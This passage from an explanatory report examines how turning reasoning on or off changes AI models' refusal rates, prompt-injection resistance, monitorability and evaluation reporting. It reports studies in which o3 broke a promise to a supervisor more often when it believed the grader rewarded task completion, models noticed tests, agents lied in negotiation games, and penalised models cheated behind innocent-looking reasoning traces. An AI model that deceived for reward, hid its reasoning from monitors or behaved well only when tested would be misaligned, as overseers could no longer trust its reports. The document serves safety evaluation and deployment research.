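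√(0.46² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.58 points

The improvement is therefore just large enough to be significant. Opus 4's improvement of 0.79 points is not significant, because it is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.86. Neither model refused harmless requests more often when it reasoned, so the gains don't seem to come from general caution.

These tests used single requests in English, and both models date from 2025. For newer models, Anthropic averages the results with reasoning on and off wherever users can choose between them. For example, the Claude Fable 5.1 system card lists a harmless response rate of 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt, but readers can't tell from this figure whether reasoning helped.

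A lower rate of harmful responses also doesn't guarantee less harm, because reasoning may make each harmful response more useful, which refusal tests don't measure. For Opus 4.1, the rate fell by a factor of about 1.65 (1.55 / 0.94), so total harm would rise if reasoning made the remaining harmful responses more than about 65% more useful to the person asking.

Anthropic tests some dangerous capabilities using versions of its models with less safety training. In one test, a model runs a simulated political influence campaign on social media. Such a version of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with the same weights as Fable 5.1, scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. The fully trained model refused to take part, despite its high capability. Anthropic doesn't report how much of that capability depends on reasoning.

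### Instructions hidden by third parties

The corrected prompt injection results described earlier also cover a coding test with a weaker attacker. Anthropic reports that, without extra safeguards, reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 3.61% to 2.68% for Opus 5 but raised it from 0.15% to 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The Sonnet 5 result rests on too few successful attacks to mean much. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, so the rates correspond to about 24 successes across seven scenarios with reasoning and about 12 across four scenarios without it.

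Results with an extra safeguard, which inspects material before the model acts on it, are another reason for caution.

| Test, with the extra safeguard | Opus 5, reasoning on | Opus 5, off | Sonnet 5, reasoning on | Sonnet 5, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, weaker attacker | 0.39% | 0.42% | 0.09% | 0.20% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 18.21% | 17.00% | 15.76% | 37.51% |
| Computer use | 0.18% | 3.29% | 1.46% | 1.04% |

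With the weaker attacker, adding the safeguard reversed the direction of reasoning's effect for Sonnet 5. It also appeared to raise the attack success rate with reasoning off, from 0.15% to 0.20%. A safeguard is unlikely to help attackers, so differences this small are probably due to chance.

Across both models, with and without the safeguard, attacks succeeded less often with reasoning on in eight of 12 comparisons, four for each model. The largest differences, for Opus 5 in computer use and Sonnet 5 against the stronger coding attacker, also favoured reasoning. These results suggest that reasoning helps models resist hidden instructions, but not reliably enough to count on in every setting.

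Even the large differences need careful interpretation. The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios. Without the extra safeguard, at least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded in one scenario when the model reasoned and in four when it didn't, so the drop depends on very few cases. Reasoning made each attempt by the stronger coding attacker on Sonnet 5 less likely to succeed, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with all 40 without reasoning. The attacker had far more attempts and knew the scenarios far better than a real one normally would.

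### What training changes

Comparing a model's two modes misses any tendency that training has created in both. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies a tendency that may arise this way. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its developers wanted, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers wanted.

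To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model to hold opposite false beliefs, using invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse.

Researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during the same reinforcement learning run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so neither is the version OpenAI released. The researchers gave both versions a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though keeping the promise meant failing the task.

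| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader wants the task finished | Broke its promise, grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues prefer to measure such gaps in log-odds for their main comparisons, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. With logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the gaps here are:

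Early: logit(0.40) − logit(0.24) ≈ 0.7

Late: logit(0.87) − logit(0.09) ≈ 4.2

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what the model thought would earn a reward. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did. This is worrying because the good behaviour could disappear when the model thinks the grader wants something else.

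A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. In 14 tests of harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference as training went on. The increase was clear in some of these tests and uncertain in others. Conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, produced much smaller changes.

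Later versions might reason for longer, which could help them recall the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues considered this and several other possibilities, and found that none adequately explained the change. Their results are good evidence that training can change when a model deceives. But the researchers didn't turn reasoning off, so the results don't show what the trace itself contributes.

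Training that rewards a model for winning could teach it to look for whatever scores points, and that behavior might persist with reasoning off. If so, the paired sibling models in Taylor and Bergen's games would differ in how often they lie, even though a same-model comparison showed no effect.

### Noticing a test

A model may behave well because it has noticed that someone is testing it. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and user's preferences as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. The researchers therefore used training instead to give the models false beliefs.

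Reasoning could plausibly make models better at recognizing tests, since it gives them more chance to detect that a scenario looks artificial. But counting how often a model mentions a test would be a poor way to compare reasoning modes. When reasoning is off, the model has no trace in which to mention the test, so recognizing it might affect the answer without appearing anywhere in the text.

There is some evidence that models can be aware of being graded without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

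Researchers could compare how models behave instead of whether they mention being tested. They could write two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one as realistic as possible, and run both with reasoning on and off. If reasoning helps a model notice tests and behave better because of them, making the signs obvious should improve its behaviour more with reasoning on than off.

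## What do these differences mean for deployment?

A deployed agent that has to plan should usually have reasoning on, at an effort level the deployer has tested on the agent's real task. But deployers don't always get the mode they chose, and turning reasoning off doesn't make a capable model safe.

### Who sets the mode

In ChatGPT, paying users can choose how much the model thinks, up to a limit set by their plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers can go up to High, while Extra High requires a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan. Free users get a single "Think" option, which runs on a cheaper model. In company workspaces, administrators may control which models staff can use.

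Changing the reasoning level can also change the model. With GPT-6 selected, every level from Instant to Extra High uses GPT-6 Sol, but Pro uses GPT-6 Astra. When subscribers on the $200 plan reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to an older model, GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium.

ChatGPT used to switch automatically from Instant to Thinking when a request looked complex. OpenAI warned during the GPT-5.5 period that users might not see a trace if the reasoning was brief, so they couldn't always tell when it had switched. The company ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, but ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT think more while Instant is selected.

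A switch like this can affect safety as well as quality. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1, the Thinking version did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, while the Instant version did better than its August predecessor in every category of the same tests. The two versions therefore need separate safety results, although these comparisons don't show which was safer overall. OpenAI has since updated GPT-5.6 Sol to make the tone and behaviour of Instant and Thinking more consistent.

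Developers who use a model through an API can set its effort level or accept the provider's default, which can differ between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives the default as medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2. A firm that uses the default and switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 by changing only the model name will therefore run one level higher. The change causes no error, so the firm may notice only that its costs, response times or results have changed.

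Prompts don't reliably control reasoning. The instruction "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in Anthropic's tests it didn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

A request can also move to another model partway through a task, for example when Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline it and an older Claude model takes over. The replacement model doesn't receive Fable's earlier reasoning, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that losing this reasoning can hurt performance on long tasks.

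Deployers should set the reasoning effort explicitly and record the model, effort level and number of reasoning tokens used for each request. Without that record, they may be unable to reproduce a failure.

### Turning reasoning off is not a safeguard

As models improve, turning off reasoning is becoming a less plausible way for a firm to stop its agent from planning anything harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning. Some of these tasks required the model to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't move its reasoning into the answer. OpenAI adds that tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the length of task that the model can do without reasoning. Anthropic likewise reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1's success at covert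 side tasks barely changed across reasoning settings.

Users may also be able to turn reasoning back up. OpenAI lets applications change the effort setting during a conversation, so a chat may not stay at low effort. Even if a firm locks the setting, users can recover some of the reasoning by asking for step-by-step working in the answer. Someone who wants help with a harmful plan can also switch to another provider or download an open-weight model.

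Cost is also a weak barrier, and it is getting weaker. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, $40 for the newer Fable 5.2 and $20 for Opus 5.5. For $100, someone could buy 200 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens from Fable 5.1, 250 from Fable 5.2 or 500 from Opus 5.5.

Turning reasoning off can make an agent less safe, since reasoning often helps models resist instructions hidden by third parties. Limits on what the agent can do are a better safeguard. For example, if the payment system rejects any purchase above $500 without a manager's approval, the limit applies at every reasoning effort level.

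### What a trace can reveal

If a purchasing agent chooses an unusually expensive supplier, it may have misread the prices or followed an instruction hidden on the supplier's website. The order looks the same in both cases, but the agent might mention the instruction in its reasoning trace.

OpenAI tests how much traces reveal by having a second model, called a monitor, answer questions about what the first model did. For example, the monitor may have to judge whether a hint changed the first model's answer, or whether the model tried to cheat on a coding task. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything. OpenAI scores it with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

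g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers, and longer reasoning traces generally revealed more. Each monitor's score was the share of real cases it flagged multiplied by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones therefore scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

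Astra's traces revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. But even Astra's longer traces could be misleading on health questions that included a patient's opinion, because the opinion shifted Astra's answers while the reasons in its traces appeared independent of it. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did, so a deployer should check the answer as well as the trace.

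A trace can also be wrong when the task creates no incentive to hide anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. A convincing trace is therefore poor evidence that a plan is valid, and the trace may be unsound even when the plan is correct.

A monitor that can read a model's reasoning trace may still miss the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies on open-weight reasoning models. In one, about security vulnerabilities, the monitor had the reference answer but did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. In the other, the monitor correctly detected when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, although the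 researchers couldn't isolate a compact mechanism inside the model that caused the change. Deployers should therefore test a monitor on the behaviour they want to catch.

Customers of the leading commercial models usually see only a summary of the reasoning trace or no trace at all, so they have to rely partly on the provider's monitoring. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs that an agent has misinterpreted its instructions and may pause or stop the conversation so the user can decide what to do.

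A firm that runs an open-weight model can inspect the full trace and the model's internal activity. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared ways to detect when a model had relied on a hint, including in models whose intermediate reasoning isn't text. The most consistent method was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model produces its answer.

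Firms that train their own models may be able to make traces more useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to write traces that retain as much information as possible about the output, which helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. Penalising suspicious reasoning is riskier. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites earlier work in which models penalised for it still cheated but wrote innocent-looking traces.

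Turning reasoning off removes the separate trace and any warning it might have contained. A suspicious trace is a good reason to stop an agent, but the agent's actions still need checking when the trace looks clean.

### An agent that negotiates for a firm

For a negotiating agent, the evidence supports turning reasoning on, starting at medium or high effort. This is an inference from similar tasks, because the negotiation studies didn't vary the reasoning mode. In betting games, more reasoning effort helped a little, but information about the opponent helped more. On Vending-Bench 2, which includes negotiating with suppliers, Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than maximum.

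The firm should first test whether extra effort still helps once it counts the negotiations that end without a deal. If *p* is the chance of a deal and *s* is the average gain from a deal compared with walking away, the expected gain from each negotiation is:

*p* × *s*

Suppose the agent reaches a deal 90% of the time at medium effort and gains an average of $1,000 per deal. At maximum effort, it bargains harder and gains an average of $1,150 per deal, but reaches one only 75% of the time. The expected gain falls from $900 to about $863, even though the signed contracts are worth more on average. A fair test would use the same simulated suppliers, with the same lowest acceptable prices, at each effort level.

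The firm should also check whether the agent lies, which it can do by comparing every factual claim in the agent's messages with its records. Models trained to reason were more likely to send false messages in games that rewarded winning, and a purchasing agent could similarly get a lower price by inventing a cheaper rival offer. The firm should run this test twice, once with only an instruction to get the lowest price and once with an added rule against false statements, because the rule may matter more than the effort level.

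### Several agents that share a resource

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either mode for agents that share a resource. Reasoning barely changed cooperation in some models and sharply reduced it in others. If the agents need to plan, it makes sense to leave reasoning on and control the sharing with separate rules.

Suppose five agents share a database that can handle 100 queries a minute. They all get quick answers if each sends 20 a minute, but if each sends 30 to finish sooner, the total rises to 150 and everyone has to wait. An agent told only to finish its own job quickly has a reason to send more than 20.

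The firm should therefore vary the instruction first. It could test two versions at several effort levels, one telling each agent to finish its own job and the other telling it to complete as much of the group's work as possible. It could also cap each agent at 20 queries, which would prevent overload in any mode but waste capacity whenever some agents were idle.

The firm has to test the whole group, because an agent that gains by taking more than its share may look excellent when tested alone. Some tests should mix effort levels, since different defaults or subscription plans could produce this mix in practice. The firm should measure the total work completed, how often the database overloads and how long the slowest agent waits. The tests should also run to the end of the job, because GPT-5.2 cooperated with generous partners for most of a game and then defected in the last round.

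### A robot that takes spoken instructions

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a study at Delft University of Technology, suggests that reasoning is useful when a robot has to plan its own route, but it compared two different models. In the study, 226 master's students used their phones to type commands for a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, so speech recognition wasn't tested.

The robot had to visit three checkpoints in any order on a grid of 7 rows and 13 columns without entering squares with obstacles. The non-reasoning model was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and the reasoning model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program checked every plan before the robot moved, so the collisions in the table are planning errors rather than real crashes.

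| Result | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plan met every requirement | 22.0% | 51.5% |
| Plan included a collision | 61.0% | 31.7% |
| Model refused to make a plan | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The difference in collisions is large, but we can't tell how much of it came from reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a newer and more capable model, so it might have planned better even without a reasoning trace. The prompts may have differed too. Dicke says both models received the same prompts, but later warns that students may have written in a different style for each model. Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off would have been a better comparison.

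Dicke also concludes that reasoning models tend to refuse when uncertain. On this task, however, the refusal rates differed by only one percentage point, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still planned a collision almost a third of the time. The hardest task required it to visit four checkpoints in order without entering any square twice. It succeeded in 22.0% of attempts and refused in 15.9%, so it produced a faulty plan in the other 62.1%.

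The stronger model helped more when students had done less of the planning themselves. When students gave only a goal, success on the first task was 13.6% with Flash-Lite and 52.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they listed at least three coordinates along the route, success was 38.1% with Flash-Lite and 46.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Detailed directions from a person can therefore make up for much of a weaker model's difficulty with planning.

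Dicke also tried larger reasoning budgets and concluded that they couldn't overcome the model's limits on the hardest task. The evidence for this is weak because the model often exceeded its budget. Dicke therefore grouped the runs by how many tokens the model actually used. When students gave only a goal, the success rate on the hardest task was 10.5% below 10,000 tokens, 39.6% from 10,000 to 15,000 and 21.8% above that. Difficult commands may have caused both long reasoning traces and failures, so we can't tell from these groups how a larger budget would affect success on the same command.

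Phrases such as "I made a mistake" in the traces may be a warning sign that a run will fail. On the hardest task, the model succeeded in 94.6% of runs whose traces had no such phrases, 58.0% of runs with one, and 7.1% of runs with three. A robot could ask for help when these phrases appear, but longer traces have more room for them, and a summary of the trace might leave them out. The deployer would need to check that the warning sign works on new tasks.

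For a robot that receives only a goal, the evidence modestly favours turning reasoning on while it plans the route. The evidence doesn't support reasoning before every small movement, since reasoning made two models worse at walking to objects and centring them in view. A separate program should check each step for collisions whether reasoning is on or off. The stop command should bypass the language model so that the robot doesn't have to finish reasoning before it stops.

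Deployers should first test what happens when the robot mishears a command. "B" and "D" sound alike, and both were checkpoints in Dicke's hardest task. A model could plan a collision-free route to the wrong one, and a collision checker would approve it. Deployers should play the same recorded commands, some with background noise, to one model with reasoning on and off, and compare wrong destinations, collisions in the plan, requests for clarification and response time.

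### Should deployers always use the highest effort?

Maximum effort is easiest to justify for hard, important tasks where a slow answer is acceptable. Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog, reports from Anthropic's system card that Claude Fable 5 solved about 11.5% of FrontierCode's Diamond tasks at low effort and 30.9% at maximum. More reasoning can also reduce the total cost if it saves enough actions, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Longer traces also generally give a monitor more information.

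Not every model benefits this much. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 stayed at around 5% to 6% on the same coding tasks at every effort level. Longer reasoning can also make results worse on some tasks.

High effort can also increase costs in ways that are hard to predict from the length of the trace. Anthropic observed Fable 5.2 starting extra agents at higher effort levels to review its own work, and warns that such agents can account for a large part of a session's cost. Responses can also be slow. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists a wait of 108 seconds before Fable 5's first token, which may be fine for a contract review but is far too long for someone waiting for a robot to respond.

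A deployer can estimate whether more effort is worth paying for. If success is worth *V*, and extra effort raises the chance of success from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the extra effort pays when:

*V* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) > extra model cost + cost of the delay

Suppose a higher effort setting adds 10,000 output tokens per task, which costs $0.40 at Fable 5.2's price, and raises the success rate from 80% to 84%. Each additional success then costs $10, so, ignoring the delay, the higher setting is worth using only if a success is worth more than that. The deployer has to measure the two success rates on its own tasks, and Anthropic advises customers to repeat this kind of test across effort settings when they switch to Fable 5.2. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI recommends starting at medium effort and raising it if the improvement justifies the extra time and tokens.

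When results are easy to check, the deployer can save high effort for the failures. Suppose a medium-effort attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 80% of the time, while a high-effort attempt costs $0.50. Trying medium first and using high effort only after a failure costs an average of:

$0.10 + 0.20 × $0.50 = $0.20

This suits delivery planning better than negotiation. A program can reject a bad delivery plan before any truck leaves, but the firm may not be able to withdraw a bad offer once the agent has sent it.

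## How should evaluators report risk across reasoning modes?

Evaluators should report dangerous capabilities at the strongest setting they can find, and report how often a model misbehaves in every mode that users can reach. Developers already do some of this, but practice varies even between system cards from the same company. Readers often can't tell which mode produced a given result.

### What developers report now

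Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 had a separate column for each mode, which showed that the model refused harmful requests slightly more reliably when it reasoned. The equivalent table in the Claude Fable 5.1 card has one figure per model. That figure is the average of the two modes for models that let users turn reasoning off, and the reasoning-on result for the others.

Mixing these figures can make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose an older model responds harmlessly to 98% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 95% with it off. Its successor always reasons and responds harmlessly to 97%. The table would list 96.5% for the old model and 97% for the new one, which looks like an improvement. But for a customer who always used reasoning, the rate of harmless responses would fall from 98% to 97%.

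Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for a newer model, labels its 41.3% score on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, "High effort". The neighbouring scores have no effort label, and the page refers readers to the system card for the methods. The label is useful because the highest effort level isn't always the best, as Claude Fable 5's results on Vending-Bench 2 showed.

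OpenAI tends to report its fast and slow models separately. GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking had separate results, and GPT-5.5 Instant later got its own card. In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with a curve across effort levels. A curve is more informative because it can show whether performance was still rising at the highest level tested. If it was, the model could probably do better with more reasoning.

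Outside evaluators sometimes give more detail than developers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the security company Irregular reports that it tested the model at xhigh effort, with up to 1,000 turns per challenge and a summary of the conversation every 100,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 had an average success rate of 11% on a set of long cyberattack scenarios. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a 9% rate for GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark.

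This small difference could be due to chance, or to Irregular having first tested a near-final version of GPT-5.4. Irregular may also have changed the settings, but readers can't check because the later account omits the effort level and turn limit.

OpenAI's newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers two models, Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, while Sol doesn't meet it. Reporting results separately for each model is especially important for ChatGPT, where changing the reasoning level can also change the model.

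### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in two versions, Thinking and Pro. The system card covers Thinking but doesn't mention Pro. OpenAI added a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, twelve days later.

Critics argued that GPT-5.2 Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that OpenAI had published no safety tests of it. They noticed the problem by accident during another project, when they ran a set of biology questions on Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The run cost about $6,000, and Pro did much better than they expected. They looked for OpenAI's own results to compare and found none. The introduction to OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) names only GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

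Others replied that Pro probably runs the Thinking model several times and selects the best result, rather than being a separate model, which would mean OpenAI had already tested the weights. The critics accepted that this was likely and corrected their account, but still wanted independent tests of Pro.

OpenAI's statements about other versions support the reply. OpenAI said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and that GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro are each the ordinary model with parallel computation. GPT-5.4 Pro very likely works the same way, although its card doesn't confirm this.

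But two systems with the same weights can have different capabilities. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a success rate of *p* = 0.1 per attempt and *k* = 8 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 57%. A system that ran eight attempts and could always recognise a correct answer would succeed almost six times as often as a single attempt. A real system would gain less, because its attempts would tend to fail on the same tasks and it would sometimes choose the wrong answer.

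The GPT-5.5 card shows that the difference between modes can be large enough to matter. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro raised the score about five times as much as moving from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI had decided in advance that an increase of 30% would need further investigation. It measured the increase in percentage points, so Pro's increase of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking was well below the threshold. As a proportion of GPT-5.4 Thinking's score, the increase was 27%, which would have been close to the threshold.

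On another test, of hands-on knowledge relevant to creating biological threats, experts scored 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below that when OpenAI excluded refusals, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. The margin is small, and OpenAI gives no confidence interval. But someone who saw only GPT-5.5's score would think neither version had reached the expert level. OpenAI left Pro out of the chart and reported its score in the text below.

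OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. It had also run its biological tests on GPT-5 Pro because the ordinary GPT-5 was already near the High threshold. These decisions suggest OpenAI accepts the critics' main point that a model may still need some new tests even if it shares weights with a tested model.

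The missing results for GPT-5.4 Pro probably mattered less than they would have for GPT-5. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High capability in biology and cybersecurity, so tests of Pro couldn't have revealed a need for that classification. But they could have shown how close Pro was to the next level, Critical. Even the critics thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have answered much of the objection with a paragraph in the card explaining what Pro was, which tests it had run on Pro, and why the other results also applied.

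Parallel attempts can also raise or lower how often a system misbehaves, depending on how it chooses among them. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer and the system makes eight. If it picks an attempt at random, the rate stays at 2%. If it always picks a harmful answer when there is one, perhaps because that answer is the most complete, the rate rises to about 15%. If it picks a harmless answer whenever there is one, the rate falls almost to zero. OpenAI doesn't disclose how Pro chooses, so outsiders can't tell which case is closest.

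Anthropic made the same kind of inference when it tested the alignment of Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that Claude Fable 5 would be similarly aligned because the underlying model is the same. This is a reasonable starting point, but the configuration around a model can change what it does.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why evaluators should specify more than a model's name. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several variants of one model checkpoint with different safeguards. An early variant with OpenAI's system-level classifiers turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards always refused. Reasoning modes didn't cause these differences, but a report that named only "GPT-6.2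 Astra" would have been ambiguous in the same way as one that omits the reasoning mode.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing reasoning modes. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their tests. The Code lists adjusting test-time compute as one way to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. Tests should also match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage and the context in which people will use the model.

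The Code also requires signatories to update their risk report after release if a change seriously undermines their earlier argument that the risks were acceptable. One of its examples of a relevant change is an increase in the computation a model uses while answering. Adding a Pro mode clearly increases that computation, although the developer could argue that the effect on risk was too small to require an update. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

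California's SB 53 is less specific. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments. The law sets no rules for effort levels or token limits, and large developers must explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. A developer could therefore decide that a Pro mode isn't a substantial modification because the weights haven't changed. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

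In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to report the exact model version they tested, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods they used and a measure of uncertainty. A developer that followed it carefully would probably disclose the reasoning setting.

None of these documents requires a separate result for each reasoning mode. A developer could comply with all of them by testing capability thoroughly at one strong setting, and customers who use a different setting still wouldn't know how the model behaves there.

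### One model, three failure rates

Suppose a model fails a safety test on 1% of requests with reasoning off and 5% with it on, and users leave reasoning off for 90% of requests. An evaluator could summarize these failure rates as a single number in at least three ways.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% | What share of all requests will fail if people keep using the model as they do now? |
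| 3% | (1% + 5%) / 2 | What share would fail if people used each mode equally? |
| 5% | The higher of the two rates | What failure rate does someone face who always uses the worse mode? |

The 1.4% figure is useful for estimating total harm. Out of a million requests, the developer should expect about 14,000 failures, with 9,000 from the 900,000 requests without reasoning and 5,000 from the 100,000 with it. More than a third of the failures therefore come from the tenth of requests that use reasoning.

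The overall failure rate can change even if the model doesn't. If the developer turned reasoning on by default and 90% of requests then used it, the rate would rise from 1.4% to 4.6%. A report that gave only the original figure would be out of date, and readers couldn't calculate the new one without the failure rate for each mode.

The plain average of 3% is the least useful of the three, because people rarely use two modes equally. In this example, it overstates the failure rate for ordinary users and understates the risk for a company that always uses reasoning. Anthropic uses this method for models with two modes in the Fable 5.1 card.

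The 5% figure matters most for misuse, because an attacker can choose the mode and try again. In ten independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once about 40% of the time with reasoning on and 10% of the time with it off. OpenAI already reports some jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra this way, plotting how often the model resists every attack as the number of attempts increases. Evaluators could plot a separate line for each reasoning mode.

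All three figures assume that the test requests resemble real ones, but they often don't, and this can greatly change the measured rate. OpenAI estimated how GPT-5.5 would behave in ordinary use by taking conversations from GPT-5.4 Thinking users, having GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and checking those replies. About 0.056% of them potentially violated OpenAI's harassment policy. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies in the harassment category were unsafe.

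The 0.056% estimate is closer to a usage-weighted rate, though OpenAI warns that the method is experimental and sometimes has significant biases. The estimate also starts from conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it reflects what that model's users asked. People who choose a faster mode may ask about different things, so the estimate could be wrong for them.

Weighting by use also doesn't account for how serious each failure is. Failures with reasoning on may be more serious, because people tend to use reasoning for harder tasks and a longer answer may give more help. If each failure with reasoning caused ten times as much harm as one without it, the 5,000 failures with reasoning in the earlier example would cause more than five times as much harm as the 9,000 without. Evaluators should therefore count the failures in each mode and describe the worst ones.

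### A reporting scheme

The scheme below combines existing practices with a few additions. The last column shows which parts come from a source and which follow from the problems described above.

| What to report | Why readers need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model, mode, effort level, token limit and number of attempts | To compare or repeat a result | Irregular's tests of GPT-5.4; partly in STREAM |
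| Reasoning tokens used in each condition | To confirm that the named mode actually ran | An addition, prompted by mislabelled tests |
| Capability at the strongest setting, with a curve over effort | To avoid underestimating what the model can do | EU Code; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card |
| Rate of misbehaviour in every mode users can reach | To show the risk each user faces | Extends Anthropic's Opus 4.1 card, which had two modes |
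| Paired difference between modes, with an interval | To tell an effect of reasoning from chance | An addition, using standard statistics |
| New results when a developer adds or changes a mode | To keep the report accurate | EU Code; OpenAI's practice for some updates |

An effort level alone doesn't describe a test, because the number of attempts can matter just as much. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports whether the model solves a hacking-competition challenge within 12 attempts, and it counts a simulated-network scenario as passed if the model succeeds in any of 16 trials. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass that scenario about 81% of the time, assuming the trials are independent. For a benchmark of vulnerable web applications, OpenAI instead averages single attempts to measure consistency. All of these methods are legitimate, but their scores aren't directly comparable.

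Evaluators should also report the token limit behind each result. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on small cybersecurity tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and performance was still improving at those limits. In one simulation, the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. This is evidence of what the model can do within 100 million tokens, and a developer shouldn't present it as the most the model could do with any number of tokens.

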